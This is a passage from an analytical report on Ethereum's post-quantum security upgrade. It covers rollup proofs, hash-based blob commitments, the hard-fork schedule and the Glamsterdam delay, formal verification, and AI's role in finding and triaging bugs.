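Each rollup's developers have to replace their proof system and update the contract that checks its proofs, because the Foundation can't do this for them with a hard fork. They can start before Ethereum changes its blobs. They also need to protect the keys that control the contract, because someone who forged signatures from those keys could install a contract that accepted false proofs.

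The simplest fix would be to send the STARK directly, but that would be expensive. Ethereum charges data-heavy transactions at least 40 gas per non-zero byte, so a 150 KB proof would cost about 6 million gas, as much as nearly 300 simple payments. Rollups could reduce the cost by combining several proofs into one. EconoTimes reported that the EIP-8288 draft, which would combine wallet signatures, reserves a place for a future proof type called leanSTARK. leanSTARK might eventually let the network combine rollups' proofs too, but the draft doesn't yet specify it.

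Optimistic rollups don't usually need a SNARK for every update, so many of them have less cryptography to replace. They still depend on blobs, and some use curve-based proofs to settle disputes.

### How far the work has come

Post-quantum work on blobs is behind the work on validators and wallets. Validators already have test networks and a shared specification that about ten client teams can run and test against, and frame transactions for wallets are scheduled for Hegotá. The hash-based blob design has prototype code and measurements from individual computers, but nobody seems to have formally proposed adding it to Ethereum, and no test network has tried it with several clients.

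Researchers haven't settled on the main components, either. Meng and colleagues plan to test proof systems other than leanVM and other ways to encode the data. They will also need to choose a safe size for the random check and decide how much proving to leave to the builder.

The Ethereum Foundation's older roadmap schedules post-quantum blobs for M*, one fork after validators would start using their new signatures. Post-quantum sampling comes later, with no date. The roadmap describes the role of combined proofs for blobs as "still being explored". Nodes might therefore have hash-based commitments before they have a post-quantum way to sample the data.

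Ethereum could work without sampling if nodes went back to downloading every blob and checked each one against an ordinary hash. Before Fusaka, nodes downloaded every blob, up to nine per block. Returning to that limit in an emergency would let rollups keep publishing data, but their fees would probably rise sharply because they would have only an eighth of the planned 72 blobs.

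## Whether the fork schedule and security work can keep pace

Ethereum can't replace validators' signatures or blob commitments without hard forks, so every target date depends on how quickly developers can complete them. Since the Merge, they have averaged about one every ten months. Full protection by December 2029 would require five consecutive forks, each taking about seven months. At the usual pace, the Foundation's reduced version would be ready in time, but full protection would arrive in 2031.

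### Ethereum's record since the Merge

| Fork | Early target | Went live | Delay | Months since previous fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapella | March 2023 | 12 April 2023 | 12 days | 6.9 |
| Dencun | End of 2023 | 13 March 2024 | 2.4 months | 11.0 |
| Pectra | First quarter of 2025 | 7 May 2025 | 5 weeks | 13.8 |
| Fusaka | Early November 2025 | 3 December 2025 | About 4 weeks | 6.9 |
| Glamsterdam | First half of 2026 | Mid-January 2027 at the earliest | At least 6 months | At least 13 |

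The early targets were informal, and the delays count from the end of each target period. Dates become much more reliable once testing is nearly over. In October 2025, Foundation coordinator Alex Stokes proposed 3 December for Fusaka, and the execution client teams agreed it was feasible, according to Binance's *Ethereum Developers Set Deadlines for Upcoming Glamsterdam Upgrade* (2025). Fusaka went live on 3 December as proposed.

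Developers have twice shipped a fork just under seven months after the previous one, and both times they started with work left over from an earlier fork. Shapella mainly delivered the withdrawals left out of the Merge. Fusaka's main feature, data availability sampling, was part of Pectra until developers split that fork in two in September 2024. Both features therefore took much longer than seven months to build.

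The Foundation wants to create the same advantage deliberately by overlapping the forks. Client teams would finish one fork while the specifications for the next matured and researchers tested parts of later ones. The Foundation acknowledges that it can't meet the 2029 target by completing the forks one after another.

Preston Van Loon, who works on the Prysm client, cited Pectra and Fusaka to argue that Ethereum's reputation for being "too slow to ship" was outdated. Shipping those two large forks in one year was an improvement, but the next fork will have taken at least 13 months.

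### What each target date would require

The Foundation's plan lists five forks after Glamsterdam: Hegotá, I*, J*, K* and L*. The starred letters are placeholders for names developers haven't chosen yet. The reduced version would be complete at J* and full protection at L*. Developers may swap the main contents of K* and L*, which would bring full protection forward by one fork.

If Glamsterdam goes live in mid-January 2027, the forks would have to follow one another at these average intervals:

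| Last fork needed | Finish in December 2027 | Finish in December 2028 | Finish in December 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegotá, the first | 11 months | 23 months | 35 months |
| J*, the third | 3.7 months | 7.7 months | 11.7 months |
| K*, the fourth | 2.8 months | 5.8 months | 8.8 months |
| L*, the fifth | 2.2 months | 4.6 months | 7.0 months |

The Foundation's figure of 7.2 months between forks assumed that Glamsterdam would go live in December 2026. A month's delay shortens the interval before each of the five later forks by only about six days. The bigger problem is that the average interval since the Merge, counting Glamsterdam, is 10.4 months. At that pace, J* would arrive around the end of August 2029, K* in July 2030 and L* in May 2031.

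Swapping K* and L* would therefore save about ten months without making anyone work faster. It would postpone a separate improvement that lets validators check a short proof of each block instead of rerunning every transaction. The swap looks worthwhile if the threat to signatures is as serious as the Foundation believes, although the new voting system would have to be ready one fork earlier.

Drake's earlier target of December 2028 is plausible for the reduced version, which would need forks about every 7.7 months. Full protection by then would need one every 4.6 months, or 5.8 with the swap. Several forks before the Merge were closer together than that. Berlin and London, for example, went live 16 weeks apart in 2021, but neither changed how validators worked.

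Reaching even J* by the end of 2027 would take three forks at London's pace. Protection that year therefore requires putting the essential parts into Hegotá, as Consensys proposes. Validators would still need time to register their new keys before the network relied on those keys, so the change would normally take two forks.

Fusaka offers a possible way around this. Developers scheduled two later increases in the number of blobs without needing another large fork, for 9 December 2025 and 7 January 2026. They could similarly open a key registry first and set a later date for the new signatures. But increasing a limit is much simpler than replacing the voting system, and client teams would have to finish nearly all the code before the first date.

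### The Glamsterdam delay

Neither of Glamsterdam's two main features involves post-quantum cryptography. One makes the existing arrangement, in which specialised builders assemble blocks for validators, part of the protocol. The other lists the accounts and records that each block uses, so that nodes can process more of the block in parallel. According to Binance, developers were expected to settle the rest of the fork by 27 November 2025, but they were still arguing about it on 11 December. EtherWorld's *Highlights from the All Core Developers Consensus (ACDC) Call #171* describes an intense debate that ended with FOCIL moving to the following fork.

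By September, Glamsterdam had missed one date on the Sepolia test network and its expected launch had slipped by months. Daodu (2026), in *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Slipped Again. Sepolia Now Targets October 6*, counted four unresolved problems on the developers' private test networks and doubted that the new Sepolia date would be met. The developers met it and announced the next trial, on the Hoodi test network, for 26 October, but called that trial off four days before it was due.

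The trouble came from two smaller changes, EIP-8037 and EIP-8038, which alter what Ethereum charges for creating and using the records that nodes store. When one contract calls another, it can limit how much gas the call may use. If a contract written years ago has a fixed limit and the price rises, the call can run out of gas and fail. Other contracts may rely on the old prices in less obvious ways.

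Developers knew about the general problem by August. They had replayed past transactions under the new prices, and the Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) warned that a small set of contracts might break or work less well. Most of these contracts needed only a higher gas limit, and the Foundation was already contacting the developers of the most affected ones. A user can usually set a higher limit for a transaction, but nobody can change a limit written into a contract whose code can't be updated.

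ChainSecurity then found a few projects that the new prices would make vulnerable, which is worse than making them stop working. Estimates of how many contracts might be affected in some way were much higher, with Brooks (2026) giving a figure of up to 15,000 in *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Puts 15,000 Contracts at Risk*. That is a very small share of Ethereum's tens of millions of contracts, but the share of contracts affected is a poor measure of how much money they hold.

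On 26 November developers decided to keep the design and set 15 December for the Hoodi trial. EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reported that they still had no date for the live network. Smith (2026), in *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade May Slip Into 2027*, had already warned that the upgrade might slip into the new year, which now looks almost certain. For Fusaka, the Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint #6* (2025) said to expect the live fork 30 days after the first developers' call following a successful Hoodi trial. By the same rule, Glamsterdam could go live around 16 January 2027 at the earliest.

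The trial will therefore run 50 days late with no change to the protocol. The delay gave developers time to investigate and warn the affected projects, and keeping a design they had already tested may well have been safer than changing it at the last moment. But an outside review in the spring, instead of the autumn, might have avoided most of the delay.

PQAI is likely to cause more disputes of this kind. Glamsterdam changes prices, while the proposal to retire old ECDSA keys would change whether some contracts recognise their owners. If each of the five forks lost 50 days this way, a December 2029 finish would become August 2030. Overlapping the work would reduce the delay. The Ethereum Foundation said in November that work on Hegotá was continuing in parallel, so the seven weeks weren't entirely lost.

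### What Hegotá has to deliver

In September the Ethereum Foundation called Hegotá "the fork that decides whether the PQ forks happen on time". Hegotá would introduce frame transactions, so that accounts could use leanSPHINCS signatures when these arrived in J*, and it would leave enough people free to prepare I* and J*. It was not meant to protect validators itself.

Some validators still use a BLS key, rather than an ordinary address, to control where their deposit goes. An attacker who forged their BLS signatures could take the deposit as well as cast wrong votes in their name. A smaller proposal, EIP-8365, would start to retire these arrangements, and developers can begin this work without waiting for the rest of the post-quantum design.

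I* would then contain the registry for validators' new keys and possibly the redesign of how blocks become final. If Hegotá runs six months late and occupies the same researchers, the registry will probably be late too, and so will everything that depends on it.

The Foundation has tried to protect those people's time. Developers proposed 62 changes for Hegotá, and the Foundation said it wanted almost nothing on the validators' side beyond FOCIL unless it directly helped with post-quantum readiness. It was more open to changes elsewhere, and wanted two privacy features to go live with frame transactions. One would let many users share a sending account without holding up one another's payments, and the other would help private transactions benefit from FOCIL. The Foundation also supported new minimum charges to limit how much data a hostile block could contain.

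All of these have good reasons behind them, but each adds code that developers must test together with FOCIL and frame transactions. The debate about speed has focused on FOCIL, which developers have already postponed once. If they want Hegotá sooner, they should examine the privacy features and the new charges as closely as FOCIL.

Protecting validators in Hegotá as well would require at least a simpler version of three features that the September plan assigns to later forks: the registry in I*, the first post-quantum part of the validators' system in J*, and post-quantum votes in L*. In September the Foundation thought client teams could start building even the smaller fork, without these features, only in late 2026. Glamsterdam's main features were already under construction in mid-November 2025, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint #7* (2025), at least 14 months before they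 could go live. At the same pace, Hegotá would arrive in early 2028.

### The minimum viable version

The Foundation's fallback, which it calls "minimum viable" post-quantum Ethereum, would include leanSPHINCS transactions for accounts, hash-based sampling for blobs and a post-quantum "heartbeat" for validators.

Blocks need full post-quantum votes to become final with the usual guarantees, and those votes would come later. With only the fallback, the network could presumably keep adding blocks, but people receiving large payments might be less sure that those blocks would stay in the chain. Exchanges could start waiting much longer before crediting deposits. Nobody can say how much protection the fallback would give against an attack on BLS signatures until researchers define the remaining guarantees.

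Its timing is more reassuring. The Foundation calculated that, counting from December 2026, J* could arrive by December 2029 even with a year between forks, a slower pace than the recent average. The blob component is the most likely to miss that date. The September plan puts it in J*, three forks earlier than the older roadmap did, but the hash-based prototype is too slow for the planned number of blobs. Developers could leave it out and rely on full downloads in an emergency, so validators and accounts wouldn't have to wait for it.

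### Speed and bugs

The Foundation accepts that a faster schedule raises the risk of bugs. In February 2025, during the Pectra fork's trial on a test network called Holesky, three execution clients used the wrong address for the deposit contract. Most validators followed an invalid chain, and the network went about two weeks without finalizing blocks. Having several clients didn't prevent the failure, because their teams had made the same mistake in the settings.

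Fusaka's trials went well, but within hours of its launch, a bug in the new version of the Prysm client overloaded many of the machines running it. The share of validators voting fell to about 75 per cent, not far above the two-thirds needed to finalize blocks. Other clients kept the network going, but if Prysm had been as popular as it was a few years earlier, finality would have stopped.

These cases don't show that speed was the cause. Pectra followed the longest gap between forks since the Merge, but its trial went worst. The amount of new code and the number of parts that must work together may matter more than the time between forks. The post-quantum forks would add a lot of new code with short gaps between forks.

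The Foundation's first response is to double its protocol security team. The team looks for flaws in the clients and the rules they follow, pays outsiders for reporting bugs, and helps client teams release fixes together. Fredrik Svantes, who led the team in 2025, also helped run the Foundation's Trillion Dollar Security project, a wider review of risks to Ethereum and its users.

The Foundation doesn't seem to have published the team's size before or after the doubling, a full list of current members, or the number who will work on PQAI. Without those details, the doubling could have added five people or fifty. The same team has to protect the live network, which remains the Foundation's first priority. More people looking for bugs won't speed up the fixes unless client teams have time to make them.

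The Foundation also wants stronger evidence before a feature enters a fork. Under its September plan, a change goes from research to a written proposal, then to a prototype and a devnet, before developers formally consider and schedule it. It can return to research after devnet testing. This is a sensible protection against haste if developers are willing to miss a date when the results are bad, and Hoodi's postponement suggests that they are.

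### What formal verification has covered

The Foundation's other answer is formal verification, which means proving that a program behaves correctly on every possible input instead of testing it on chosen ones. Suppose leanXMSS requires the digits in a signature to add up to 200. Developers could test the signature-checking program on millions of bad signatures and still miss the one it wrongly accepts. A proof would show that the program rejects every signature whose digits don't add up to 200. A small, well-studied program would check each step of the proof.

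leanVM needs this more than most software, because every client may depend on the same proving code. A complete proof would have to show that its method rejects false statements, that its code follows the method, and that the instructions the processor runs match the code. So far, the public results cover much less.

| Part of the upgrade | Computer-checked work in public | Still to cover |
|---|---|---|
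| leanXMSS | A proof for XMSS, the standard scheme it comes from | Its own way of turning votes into digits, and the clients' code |
| leanVM | Work on some of the mathematics behind such proving systems | The complete system and its code |
| Hash-based blobs | A proof for an idealised version of the core | Sampling and the real implementation |

Manuel Barbosa, François Dupressoir and colleagues published the proof for XMSS in 2023. Three years earlier, other researchers had found a mistake in a published security argument for this family of signatures. Nobody found a way to exploit the mistake, and cryptographers later repaired the argument, but specialists had missed it when they read the flawed version. Having a computer check every step is a good way to catch such mistakes.

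The most relevant public work for leanVM is ArkLib, a library of proofs about SNARK components, written in the Lean proof language. leanVM is written in the programming language Rust, not Lean, so a proof about the mathematics still has to be connected to the code. Nobody seems to have published a finished proof that does this. The Ethereum Foundation expects work on proofs of Ethereum's transaction processing to produce tools and verified components that the post-quantum project can reuse.

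People also have to check that the specification itself is right. A list of post-quantum discussions on ethresear.ch showed 147 views for the August post on verifying the blob design and 2,713 for one on combining lattice signatures. Views are a crude measure, but few people seem to have studied the blob post.

Formal verification has a good record within those limits. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems for keeping groups of computers in agreement, and found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. The bugs came from mistaken assumptions about the surrounding software, such as the operating system, and from errors in the specifications and tools. Ethereum's new code will also depend on a lot of unverified software, including the programs that send votes between nodes.

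Verification wouldn't have prevented Glamsterdam's delay either. The clients could have followed EIP-8037 perfectly and still made some contracts vulnerable, because the problem was the new rule's effect on code that other people had written. Verification also can't show that validators' votes will arrive in time or that a staking company will keep its keys safe.

### AI as attacker and defender

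AI makes ordinary bugs easier for everyone to find. Ethereum's clients are open source, so an attacker can search the same code as the Foundation. An attacker needs only one serious flaw, while defenders have to find as many as they can, work out which reports are real, and persuade node operators to install the fixes. A published fix can also reveal the flaw, and AI helps attackers work it out faster.

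Defenders spend a growing share of their time sorting bug reports. In *AI Agents & Ethereum Protocol Security*, Mathew (2026) reported in July that AI agents had transformed how the Foundation's security team does this work. An agent can produce a convincing report about a bug that doesn't exist, and someone still has to check it. Agents can also help with the checking, for example by trying to reproduce the failure on a test network. A report with a working test is much quicker to judge than one that only describes a problem.

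Defenders have a clear advantage with new code because they can search it for bugs before any money depends on it. PQAI's signatures and proofs will spend years on test networks, where developers can check them with each new AI model. Clients and contracts already in use don't have that protection. The benefit would be smaller for a 2027 upgrade, since developers would have checked the code with fewer generations of models before it went live.

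AI also makes formal verification much more practical. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof of seL4, the core of a small operating system. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years, including building the tools. At that rate, verifying leanVM by 2029 would need a large team of rare specialists. AI models can now write much of a proof, and nobody has to trust them, because the checking program rejects any step that doesn't follow. People can spend their time on the specification.

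A design change can make part of a finished proof out of date, and the design isn't final. The recommended change from Poseidon to Keccak affects both leanXMSS and leanVM, and developers haven't settled the size of signatures or how nodes will merge proofs. AI can help repair the proof after a change, but people must review the specification again, so client teams will need to stop changing the design well before the fork that depends on it.
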